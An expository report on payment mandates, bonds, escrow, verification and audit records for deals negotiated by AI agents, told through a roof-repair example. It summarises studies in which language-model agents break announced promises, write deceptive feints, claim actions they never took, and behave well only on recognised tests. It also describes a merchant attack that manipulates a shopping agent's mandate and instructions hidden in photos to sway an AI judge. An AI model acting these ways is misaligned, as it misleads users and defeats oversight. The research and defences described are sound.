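An early concern about AP2 was replay, in which someone presents the same signed mandate twice. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addressed this problem in the protocol's first version. Version 0.2 bars an agent from presenting a further open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Without that rule, an agent that had accepted one roofer's $4,700 offer and heard nothing back might accept another's for $4,600, and the homeowner would owe $9,300 on two deals that each met the limit. But the rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The companies checking mandates therefore have to keep a record of those they have seen, and *ActWithin* notes that AP2's guidance also puts fixed checks around the agent's signing key. Aviv and colleagues still list reuse as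 a medium-severity threat and score it slightly higher when several agents work at once.

Vague instructions cause problems before anyone signs a mandate. An agent told to "fix the roof" has to decide whether that includes the gutters. Aviv and colleagues describe agents that fill such gaps themselves and produce a mandate broader than the user meant. Reading the draft back to the homeowner helps if they notice what is missing, which is harder than noticing what is wrong.

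The other side can also mislead the agent while it drafts a mandate. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. In one, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. Misleading terms from the merchant, combined with a weakened check inside the shopping agent, produced a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who received the money. The user approved it on the trusted surface because the explanation looked reasonable, and the merchant then charged $80 with every signature valid.

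These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but they don't measure how often anyone will try them. Aviv and colleagues suggest that the screen should show the exact maximum, point out any missing restriction, and refuse a maximum above the user's own limit. For that to work, the homeowner's limit has to reach the screen by a route the agent can't alter, such as the homeowner typing $5,000 there.

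A mandate can fail to reflect what the user wants even without an attacker. The homeowner may have quarrelled with this roofer years ago and would refuse the deal at any price, but the agent had no list of merchants to avoid and the signed limits allowed the deal. The signature proves only that someone approved those limits, which did not fully capture the homeowner's intent, although AP2's documentation describes it as proof of intent. The law of agency determines whether such a deal still binds the homeowner.

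### How often to ask

The homeowner could avoid most of these problems by approving the final checkout in person, which AP2 also supports. The agent would still find the roofer and negotiate, and the homeowner would see $4,700, the roofer's name and the listed work before anything became final.

Asking the user to confirm every transaction can lead to approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without reading because requests come too often. Blackburn and colleagues argue that confirming every transaction would also make delegation meaningless, though they offer no data on fatigue. The closest evidence is indirect, from Kadaboina's account, in which the typical user barely glanced at the terms before accepting them. The camera buyer did look at the request and still approved it, so the quality of the requests matters at least as much as their number.

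*Provable Authority* sets thresholds for when an agent needs a person's approval. The agent can make routine payments to established suppliers on its own. A person must approve the exact transaction if it involves a new payee, a changed bank account, a higher amount or an irreversible payment, and that approval does not widen what the agent may do next time.

By that standard, the roof deal should not have closed without the homeowner's approval, because the roofer is a new payee and $4,700 is a large sum for a household. Answering one question about a repair that happens once in twenty years would not burden the homeowner. The case for letting an agent act without asking is much stronger when a landlord's agent reorders the same smoke alarms every month.

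Approval thresholds also need to apply to the running total. If the homeowner asks to approve anything over $1,000, the roofer's agent could propose five invoices of $940 for successive stages of the work. None would need approval, though together they come to $4,700.

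## Making promises between agents reliable

A signed mandate shows the roofer that the homeowner authorised a $4,700 payment, but it gives the roofer no reason to do the job properly. Suppose a thinner material looks the same from the ground and costs $600 less. A roofer who cares only about money will use it if that pays better than keeping the promise, whatever the roofer's agent wrote to the homeowner's agent. The homeowner has a similar incentive once the roof is finished, because refusing to pay would save $4,700.

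A commitment device is an arrangement that makes breaking a promise costly or impossible. The roof deal already has one, the roofer's $1,000 bond.

### How large a bond has to be

Suppose the homeowner has already paid, and somebody may later discover the thinner material. Cheating saves the roofer $600 for certain and costs $1,000 if it is discovered, so keeping the promise pays only if the chance of discovery is at least 60%. At 50%, the expected cost of cheating is $500, so the roofer still comes out $100 ahead on average.

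Doubling the bond to $2,000 halves the required chance of detection to 30%. That helps when inspections are unreliable, but it ties up more of the roofer's money. Because leaks can take months to appear, a marketplace might hold each bond for six months. A roofer who repairs ten roofs a month would then have 60 bonds outstanding, worth $60,000 at $1,000 each or $120,000 at $2,000 each.

Verifiers also penalise honest people by mistake. Suppose a roofer who cheats loses the bond 70% of the time and an honest one loses it 15% of the time. Cheating raises the roofer's expected loss by only 55% of $1,000, or $550, so cheating still pays even though detection is above 60%. A $2,000 bond makes cheating unprofitable, since 55% of $2,000 is $1,100. But an honest roofer now expects to lose $300 a job to mistakes instead of $150, and will probably add that to the price.

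### When future business is enough

A roofer may keep a promise even without a bond in order to win the next job. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (here, keep a promise) or defect (break it). If both cooperate, each earns a reward R of 3. If both defect, each earns a punishment payoff P of 1. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation payoff T of 5 and the other player earns 0. In a single game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players earn 1 each instead of the 3 each they would earn by cooperating.

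Now let them play repeatedly, and let δ be how much the next game counts compared with this one. A δ of 0.5 could mean a 50% chance that there will be a next game. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now earns 5 today and 1 in every later game, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation pays if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. In general, the condition is

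δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A landlord with forty houses probably offers a roofer enough future work to meet this condition, but a homeowner who needs one repair every twenty years does not. Reputation can make up for this if later customers can see how the roofer treated the homeowner, because δ then covers the roofer's future work for all of them.

This breaks down if the roofer's agent can return under a new name. If customers treat newcomers normally, a roofer who cheats and re-registers earns 3 in later games instead of 1. Replacing P with 3 in the condition gives (5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 1, so the next game would have to count as much as this one, and no roofer's future is that certain. A new identity therefore has to cost something. If the roofer pays for it when the next game starts, cheating is no longer profitable once δ times the cost is at least 2. If δ is 0.5, the cost must be at least 4,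 which is more than an honest player earns in a whole game. A marketplace could impose this cost by demanding a larger bond from newcomers, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

Language models don't seem to reward a good record. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four games in which they could cooperate or defect. In one version, agents met a new partner each round and could see that partner's recent record. The models defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, as one would hope. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so an agent with a bad record would have done best to discard it.

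### Agents that read each other's code

Bonds and reputation penalise an agent after it breaks a promise. Software allows another approach, because one program can read another before either acts. In 2004 Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's text and then decides what to do. A program equilibrium is a set of programs where no player could gain by submitting a different one.

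*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) summarises Tennenholtz's example of a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the original defects against it, and that player earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even if the players never meet again.

Exact matching is brittle, though. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that if someone writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two programs with the same logic also defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python. Two roofing companies' agents would almost never match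 character for character.

A sturdier program looks at what the other program will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues study one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one, so other programs can't exploit it.

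Two DupocBots cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each is waiting for a proof about the other. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists.

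Duclaux and colleagues verified their results with Lean, software that checks proofs mechanically. They also showed that DupocBot defects against a more trusting program, one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other, so any proof that one program finds has a mirror image of the same length, and the two programs always make opposite moves. Since DupocBot cannot be exploited, it must be the one that defects, and the trusting program earns 0.

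Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible, so they study programs that simulate the other program instead. Oesterheld devised one that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every layer has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so it runs to 20 layers on average. A program that always defects against this one would earn 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. With three players, each simulation starts two more and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they all stop at the same point.

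None of this makes the roofer use thicker material, because the homeowner's agent can read the program that negotiates, but a person decides what goes on the roof. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other side sees, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, where players can't read each other's programs. Showing a program can also reveal more than it should, since a roofer's agent that shows its full instructions also shows its $4,400 floor. The method is better suited to promises that software itself carries out, such as holding a price until Friday.

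Language models can read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names removed and 84% with every identifier in the code scrambled. Newer models presumably do better.

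In the next experiment, agents all running on one model, Kimi K2, wrote programs to play against each other and rewrote them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some agents were told to deceive where that helped. They put feints in their programs, so open code evidently does not guarantee honesty, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. In a simulated population where more successful types spread, both cooperative and deceptive agents could survive in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a more complicated game agents that simply maximised their score displaced both.

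### Whether language models keep their word

Most agents negotiate in ordinary language without showing their code, so it matters whether they do what they say they will. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models in six one-shot games. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives a diner 5 more points of enjoyment than a cheap one and adds $6 to the bill. In a group of five, a diner who announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one pays $1.20 extra, and the other four pay the rest.

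Across all the games, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models took 72.9% of the chances to benefit themselves by departing from the announced action without harming the group, and 38.4% of the chances to do so at the group's expense. In most breaches, the model's written reasoning showed little or no awareness that it was departing from what it had announced.

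These figures probably overstate how often an agent would break a real agreement. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were abandoning positions they had not chosen. The prompts told the models to maximise their own outcome, and there was no penalty for a breach. A roofer's promise to a homeowner, with an agreed price and date, would be a good deal firmer than these announcements.

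Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, a companion study, let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The results depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
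| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents' private plans already included over 90% of the breaches. Not all breaches did harm. In the restaurant game, Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Playing again reduced breaches in some cases. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game but only 6% in the second. In another game, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% to over 30%.

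The study's most relevant result for the roof deal comes from groups that mixed models. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. If the two agents in the roof deal run on different models, one may treat "I can hold 30 June for you" as a reservation while the other treats it as only a polite remark.

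An agent can also make a promise that it has no means of keeping. A chatbot that offers to check the roof on 1 July may not run again until the homeowner next writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 293 requests, such as reminders and callbacks. In 45.9% of their replies, four small open models with no tools and no information about their own set-up promised something they could not do or reported doing something they had not done. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 4.4%, because it usually declined or asked a question instead, but it also judged its own replies.

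Telling the small models when they would next run nearly halved these failures where the request was impossible, but had no effect where the agent had a scheduler and did not use it. Having a checker flag bad replies for rewriting worked better. Tang and colleagues also count promises made on behalf of a third party the agent cannot instruct. If the roofer's agent says the scaffolders will come on Tuesday but has no way of booking them, the homeowner has no commitment from anyone.

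Commitment devices help a great deal. Tewolde and colleagues compared several on a scale where 0% is what agents earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate.

| Arrangement | Average result across six models |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, who can see each other's recent rounds and those of each other's past partners | 23% |
| New partners, who can see only each other's recent rounds | 32% |
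| Same partner repeatedly | 59% |
| A neutral mediator that agents can let choose for them | 70% |
| A contract that moves payments between agents according to what they do | 80% |

In a simulated population where the better-earning models spread, repetition, mediation and contracts all came close to 100%. Contracts did well partly because the game recorded exactly what each agent did and moved the payments automatically, and a roof repair has no such system.

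### Following the $4,700 through escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has done what was promised. When a homeowner hires a roofer, for example, escrow protects the homeowner from paying for work that is never done, and it also protects the roofer from going unpaid. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) specifies how agents could arrange escrow, with bonds and subcontracts.

PACT is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the process that produces many internet standards. It is one independent author's proposal and has no standing as a standard. The September 2026 version expires on 8 March 2027 and, under its own terms, can be cited only as "work in progress". Software can check that PACT's files are in the right format, but Sharma knows of no buyer, seller or escrow service exchanging messages with it.

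The first version also covered bidding, using a sealed-bid auction in which the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. If one roofer's agent bid $4,400 and another bid $4,700, the first would get the job at $4,700. An agent has no reason to exaggerate, because its own bid decides only whether it wins. Sharma removed the auction from the September version because it was a separate subject, so the current draft begins after the parties have a price.

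The homeowner's and roofer's agents both sign a contract that lists the price, the deadline, the test for acceptable work, the bond and the rule for releasing the money. A service that PACT calls the facilitator then holds three sums: the $4,700 price, the $1,000 bond, and a fund of, say, $200 for checking the work. When the roof is finished, the roofer submits evidence in the agreed form. Missing evidence counts as failure. Otherwise a separate verifier applies the test and signs a verdict. If the work passes, the roofer receives the $4,700, but the facilitator keeps the bond until the challenge period ends. If the roofer submits nothing valid by the deadline, the $4,700 goes back to the homeowner.

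The 60% figure assumed that the roofer had already been paid. If the $4,700 is still in escrow when a verifier finds the thinner material, the roofer could lose up to $5,700 to save $600, so a detection chance of about 11% is enough to deter the substitution. Escrow is a stronger deterrent than doubling the bond, but only for faults found before the roofer is paid. It also gives the homeowner a reason to complain about a good roof, since a successful complaint would make it free.

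PACT's own rule is stricter, because it guards against a seller who does worthless work and keeps the whole price. The bond must be at least price × (1 − q)/q, plus any money released before the verdict, where q is the chance that somebody detects and proves cheating in time. For a $4,700 roof with nothing released early, this gives:

| Chance of detection | Minimum bond |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0 |
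| 90% | $522 |
| 80% | $1,175 |
| 60% | $3,133 |
| 50% | $4,700 |

A $1,000 bond is enough only if the chance of detection is at least 82.5%. If the roofer also wants $500 up front for materials, the minimum bond at a 90% chance of detection rises to $1,022, so the facilitator has to refuse the contract. The formula is sound, and Sharma credits it to older work on deterrence. The weak point is q, the probability of detection, which the parties declare themselves unless they have every job checked.

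If the work fails, the $4,700 goes back to the homeowner, and the checking fund reimburses anyone who proved the fault. The bond then compensates the homeowner, with the amount depending on a setting in the contract. One setting covers only money already released to the seller, so a homeowner whose $4,700 never left escrow would get nothing from the bond for a ruined ceiling. Whoever reported the fault gets a bounty, and the rest of the bond goes by default to a destination outside the deal, so that buyers don't profit from false complaints. The agents in the roof deal agreed on a $1,000 bond without saying who would receive it.

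The roofer may hire a scaffolder, whose agent signs a second contract with the roofer as buyer. If the scaffolder posts a $300 bond and never turns up, the roofer collects up to $300 but still owes the homeowner a finished roof. Without this rule, a roofer could subcontract the whole job to a shell company with a very small bond and offer the homeowner that bond as the only remedy. The scaffolder's contract, including time for disputes, must also end before the homeowner's. If the roof is due on 30 June with a 14-day challenge period, the homeowner's contract stays open until 14 July. A scaffolding contract due on 20 June, with seven days for challenges and seven for disputes, ends in time, on 4 July.

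When a contract ends, the facilitator signs a record of the outcome without needing the loser's consent. These records could support a reputation system, since nobody can fake them without the facilitator's key. But a roofer could open two accounts, hire itself and pass its own inspections. It would get the price and bond back each time, so a good history would cost it only the fees and the temporary use of the money.

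The facilitator could also steal all the money it holds. Sharma's design leaves signed evidence of such a theft but doesn't prevent it. One alternative is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically when conditions are met. PACT's example pays on a blockchain in USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar. No employee can steal money that only the program controls, but the program can't check the roofer's work, so somebody has to report whether it was done.

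### Deciding whether the roof is fixed

Some work is easy to check. Reid and colleagues note that a program can test software and that errors show up quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. PACT works best when the parties agree on an automatic test before the work starts and running the test costs a tiny fraction of the price. A roof repair has no such test, though tests for parts of it come close.

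A moisture sensor in the loft could detect whether water is getting in, but the agents would have to word the condition carefully. Sharma warns about tests that a seller can pass by delivering almost nothing, such as a minimum accuracy rate that a single correct row of data would satisfy. "No water for seven days" has the same flaw, because an unrepaired roof would pass in a dry week. Running a hose over the roof for an hour would be a better test. Even then, the sensor wouldn't detect thin material, and a roofer who installed the sensor could put it somewhere dry.

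A human inspector can climb up and measure the material for $200, about 4% of the price. Sharma estimates that checking every job is affordable when a check costs well under 1% of the price, that checking a sample makes sense at around 1%, and that above roughly 10% no realistic bond would make it worthwhile for outsiders to look for faults. A homeowner has only one roof to check, but a marketplace could inspect a sample of roofs. If it inspects half of them and its inspectors catch thin material 80% of the time, the chance of detection is 40%. At that rate, once the roofer has been paid, it would take a $1,500 bond to deter them from using thin material to save $600.

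Sampling works only if roofers can't tell which roofs the marketplace will inspect. Duclaux and colleagues note that an AI system can likewise behave well on every input it recognises as a test. PACT deals with this by choosing what to inspect based on both the delivery itself and a secret number that the buyer fixes before the seller delivers, so neither side can steer the choice.

Inspectors can also take bribes. A roofer who stands to lose $5,700 could pay an inspector $2,000 to say nothing, and both would be better off than if the inspector had reported the fault for a $500 bounty. PACT pays the full bounty to everyone who independently finds the fault, which makes bribery more expensive. It also lets the buyer bring a challenge. Sharma acknowledges that a seller can still pay off a lone discoverer. PACT also bars a verifier from sharing an identity with either party, but it compares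 only their online identifiers, so it wouldn't detect that an inspector is related to the roofer.

An AI judge working from photographs would be far cheaper. Tang and colleagues tested an AI judge on an easier task, deciding whether a chatbot's reply contained an empty promise. They compared their automated checker, which uses GPT-6.1 Sol as its judge, with 400 human labels. Agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, that would mean agreeing 85% of the time. The checker's mistakes were mostly false alarms.

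False alarms matter a lot when most roofers are honest. Suppose an AI judge makes the wrong call on 10% of good roofs and 10% of bad ones, and 50 roofs in every 1,000 are bad. It catches 45 of the bad roofs but also fails 95 good ones, so about two-thirds of the roofers it fails did nothing wrong. If failing meant automatically losing the bond, honest roofers would lose $95,000. An AI judge could decide which roofs a person should look at, but it shouldn't be able to take anyone's bond by itself. The photographs are also a weakness, because the roofer chooses them and text inside an image could contain instructions aimed at the judge.

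### Promises that are too strong

A bond lets someone break a promise when there is a good reason. Suppose a storm tears the roof off a clinic on 28 June, and the clinic offers the roofer $3,000 extra to come at once. If the roofer goes, forfeits $1,000 to the homeowner and finishes the homeowner's roof two weeks late, all three may be better off. An unbreakable commitment would rule this out.

Strict enforcement also makes mistakes hard to undo. Suppose the agents misread a photograph and write a test for the north side of the roof, when the leak is on the south. The roofer repairs the north side, the verifier passes the work and the program pays. A human holding the money could call both sides and sort it out, but PACT's facilitator may not use discretion, and a smart contract has none. A court might order the roofer to repay the money, but that would cost much more than a phone call.

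Unbreakable promises help whichever agent first uses one to make a threat. The roofer would accept any price from $4,400, and the homeowner would pay up to $5,000. Suppose the roofer's agent locks itself into rejecting anything below $4,990 and can prove it. The homeowner's agent must then choose between saving $10 and getting no deal, so it should accept. But if the homeowner's agent has meanwhile locked itself into paying no more than $4,410, there is no deal, and the two sides lose the $600 they could have shared. Readable programs don't prevent this. As Cooper and colleagues explain, Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold it down to. Those outcomes include a price of $4,990 as well as an even split at $4,700.

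Reliable promises also help cartels. Suppose three roofers in a town agree never to charge less than $4,950. Each would gain by quietly undercutting the other two, and that temptation is a large part of why cartels are unstable. If their agents can read each other's pricing programs, or each posts a bond that it forfeits for undercutting, the temptation disappears. The roofers then cooperate in their prisoner's dilemma, and homeowners pay higher prices as a result.

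Duclaux and colleagues tested this in simulations with programs that had only partial information about each other. The more the programs could learn about their opponents, the more cooperation they sustained. The researchers conclude that designers should control how much agents can find out about one another. For example, a marketplace could let a homeowner's agent, but not rival roofers' agents, inspect a roofer's program, though a rival could get round this by posing as a homeowner.

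## Recording and auditing what agents agreed

Suppose the homeowner complains on 1 July that the roof still leaks, and the roofer answers that 30 June was only a target. Whoever holds the $1,000 bond must decide who is right, weeks after the agents exchanged messages that neither the homeowner nor the roofer read. That person needs an audit record, which is evidence of what the two sides agreed and did that a later reviewer can check without trusting either side.

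The reviewer has to establish who made each promise, to whom, and on what condition. They need the exact version of the offer, because the roofer's agent may have sent one that included carting away the old tiles and another that didn't. They also need the marketplace terms in force at the time and a dated record of what happened next. The homeowner's signed mandate, which authorises the spending, is only one part of this evidence.

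### Writing down a promise

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which programs with different owners deal with each other, worked on this problem long before language models could negotiate. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, defined this kind of commitment in 1991. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write it as

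C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor promises the creditor that it will bring about the consequent (the result) if the antecedent (the condition) becomes true. The roof deal has two such promises, and the bond adds a third that matters only if the roofer breaks the first.

| Promise | Debtor | Creditor | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Roofer | Homeowner | None | Roof repaired by 30 June |
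| Payment | Homeowner | Roofer | Roof repaired | $4,700 paid |
| Bond | Roofer | Not agreed | Repair promise broken | $1,000 paid |

The condition for payment needs careful wording. If it is "roof repaired", a roofer who finishes on 5 July still earns $4,700, but if it is "roof repaired by 30 June", the homeowner could get the late repair without paying for it.

A reviewer can't infer one party's commitment from the other's. Telang and colleagues point out that a merchant who promises a coffee for $9 has not committed the customer to paying $9. Likewise, a record containing only the roofer's promise would not show that the homeowner owed anything.

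Each promise moves through a set of states, and the payment promise can pass through any of them:

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The condition has not come true yet | The agents have agreed, and work has not started |
| Detached | The condition has come true, so the debtor owes the result outright | The roofer repairs the roof |
| Satisfied | The result has happened | The homeowner pays $4,700 |
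| Violated | The debtor owes the result, but it can no longer happen or the debtor cancels | The homeowner refuses to pay for the finished roof |
| Expired | The condition can no longer come true | A fire destroys the house before the repair |
| Terminated | The creditor releases the debtor, or the debtor cancels before the condition comes true | The roofer waives the bill |
| Pending | The debtor has suspended the promise | The homeowner puts the job on hold |

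The repair promise has no condition, so the roofer owes the repair from the start. While the roof is unrepaired, "roof repaired by 30 June" is false, but it can still become true until the end of that day. After that it can't, so the promise is violated and the bond falls due.

The payment promise is flawed because it has no deadline. A homeowner breaks it by openly refusing to pay, but not by answering "next week" indefinitely. The roofer could also return in ten years, fix the roof and claim $4,700. *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015), a language for specifying commitments, gives rules for writing promises that must eventually either expire or count as broken. A marketplace could apply such rules before accepting a deal.

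Under these definitions, a homeowner who cancels after the repair breaks the payment promise, but one who cancels a week earlier only terminates it, even if the roofer has already bought the materials. The roofer would still owe the repair, because the promise to repair has no condition. A better draft would make the repair conditional on the $4,700 being in escrow.

### Working out who kept their word

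With Cupid, a database query works out the state of each promise from a record that contains only events, such as a quote, a payment or a shipment, so nobody has to declare that a promise is broken. In one example, which *Tosca* (2017) adapts to messages between agents, a merchant's quote creates a promise to ship within five days of payment if the customer pays within ten days. The promise expires if the customer pays late, and the merchant violates it by shipping late. One promise can also depend on what happens to another, so Chopra and Singh can add a 110% refund that falls due if the merchant fails to ship, much like the roofer's bond.

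Anyone with the same events gets the same answer, which is an improvement on A2A, where the roofer's agent can mark its own task "completed". But the events need identifiers, because, as Chopra and Singh show, a carelessly written promise to deliver goods on payment can oblige a merchant to deliver every item it sells. If a landlord sends the same roofer two payments of $4,700 in one week, each payment needs an identifier for the job it covers.

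Someone also has to observe the events that determine a commitment's outcome, and *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* requires that the creditor be able to do so. The homeowner can see water coming through the ceiling but not the thickness of the material under the tiles, so the record needs an inspector's report on the thickness.

### Who may set a term, and who may drop it

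A log of messages would show a date changing from 30 June to 30 July, but not whether the agent that changed it had the right to. *Langshaw*, a language for writing protocols (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024), gives each term a "sayso", a ranking of who may set it. In the paper's purchase example, the buyer outranks the seller on the item, the seller outranks the buyer on the price, and only the buyer can set the delivery address. If both try to set the item at the same moment, the buyer's choice stands. Once either has set a term, it stays fixed for that purchase, so a second price would need a new identifier.

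Langshaw also has rules for actions that conflict. A "nono" makes two actions mutually exclusive, such as accepting and rejecting the same quote. A "nogo" prevents one action from following another, so a seller can't send instructions to the shipper after the buyer has rejected the quote. Software can check a protocol before anyone uses it. When Singh and colleagues removed the rule against both accepting and rejecting, their checker found that a buyer could reject the goods while the shipper was delivering them. Checking that a protocol always ends took less than a second for each of 13 small protocols. The tests did not measure how well language models follow such rules.

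Dropping a promise also needs a rule. In the scheme of Telang and colleagues, only the creditor can release the debtor. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) sets out a test of whether agents respect this. In the test, an agent in a busy staff chat channel has promised one person something, and then a message suggests that nobody needs it any more. The message may be a direct cancellation, a relayed one or an automated notice. The agent can ask the person it made the promise to, who in some versions still wants the action. The roofer's agent would face the same choice if the homeowner's brother wrote that there was no hurry about the roof. The record should therefore show who released the roofer from the deadline.

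### Making later changes visible

None of this helps if the roofer can edit the record afterwards. Hashes, the short fingerprints that digital signatures rely on, make edits visible. Suppose the roof deal has three records: the offer, the acceptance and the roofer's report of completion. In a hash chain, the acceptance includes the hash of the offer, and the report includes the hash of the acceptance.

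If the roofer later changes $4,700 to $4,900 in the offer, its hash no longer matches the one in the acceptance. The roofer could then rewrite the acceptance, but that would change the acceptance's hash, so the report would need rewriting too. If the roofer has the only copy and nobody else has signed it, the roofer can rewrite everything undetected. The homeowner's agent can prevent this by keeping the latest hash, which is typically only 32 bytes long and won't match the rewritten records.

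A chain has two other weaknesses. Someone can cut off the newest records, and the shorter chain will still look intact. The two parties can also rewrite the whole chain together, as a homeowner and a roofer might do to backdate a repair contract for an insurance claim. Kadaboina explains that signatures prove who signed but not when, and that they can't reveal this kind of collusion. Lodging the latest hash with an outsider as soon as it exists fixes both weaknesses.

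An outsider who keeps hashes for a whole marketplace soon has a great many of them. With a chain, showing that one old record is still in place can mean recomputing every later hash, perhaps a million of them. A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. It takes four steps:

1. The log operator hashes each record.
2. The operator joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. The operator pairs and hashes the results again, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left.
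4. The operator signs the root and publishes it.

Suppose there are eight records and the roof deal is the third. To prove that it is in the tree, the operator supplies the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The reviewer hashes the roof deal and combines the result with each of these in that order. If the final result equals the published root, the record is in the tree and nobody has altered it. Three hashes are enough because 2³ = 8.

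Each additional hash doubles the number of records that a proof can cover. A proof for a log of a million records therefore needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log of a billion records needs about 30. A similarly short proof can show that the operator has only added records to the end of the log since yesterday.

### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

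The web already depends on logs like this. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a file in which an issuing company vouches that an encryption key belongs to the bank's domain. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created a false certificate for Google's domains, which somebody used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates without proof of submission to such logs.

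The logs make a false certificate hard to hide, though they don't stop an issuer from making one. In 2015, Google found from the logs that the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested.

Certificate Transparency works because browsers refuse unlogged certificates and website owners watch the logs for their own names. No browser enforces logging for roofing deals, but an escrow service could by refusing to hold money for an unlogged deal. A log's operator might also show the homeowner one tree and the inspector another, so people who rely on a log have to compare the roots they receive. Unlike certificates, a household's repair contract isn't public, so a public log of agents' deals should hold hashes of the deals, not the deals themselves.

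### Four designs for agents' records

*ATXN* (Stone, 2026) gives the fullest list of what the record of one transaction should contain. It is an Internet-Draft, like PACT, from the company SwarmSync.AI. The record has five signed parts: what the principal wants, the limits on the agent, the payment authorisation, proof of delivery, and a period in which the principal can still revoke. Liability begins once the limits and the payment authorisation are signed, even if nothing is ever delivered. For all but the smallest transactions, three out of five time services must sign each timestamp, which would help in a dispute over whether the roofer finished on 30 June or 1 July.

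ATXN's most useful idea is its two levels of validity. A record confirmed only by the two sides holds between them as long as neither objects. An outsider can judge a dispute only if someone with no stake in it has also signed. In Stone's example, an agent with a $50 limit buys running shoes for $42, and the courier, FedEx, signs to confirm delivery. That signature shows that a parcel arrived, but not that it contained the right shoes. A roof repair has no courier, so an inspector would have to sign. In the shoe example, both sides also name an arbiter in advance, and that arbiter belongs to SwarmSync.

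Kadaboina's Anumati covers the terms behind a deal. It distinguishes proof of acceptance, a dated "I agree", from proof of adherence, a record that the agent considered the relevant clause each time it acted. The marketplace publishes its terms clause by clause with a version number and a hash. The homeowner's agent must then record whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it. Before each action, it notes the clause that applies, its decision and its reason. If the marketplace raises its cancellation fee in May, the agent has to process the new version before it can deal there again. It must also process the terms again if its underlying model changes, because the new model may interpret a clause differently.

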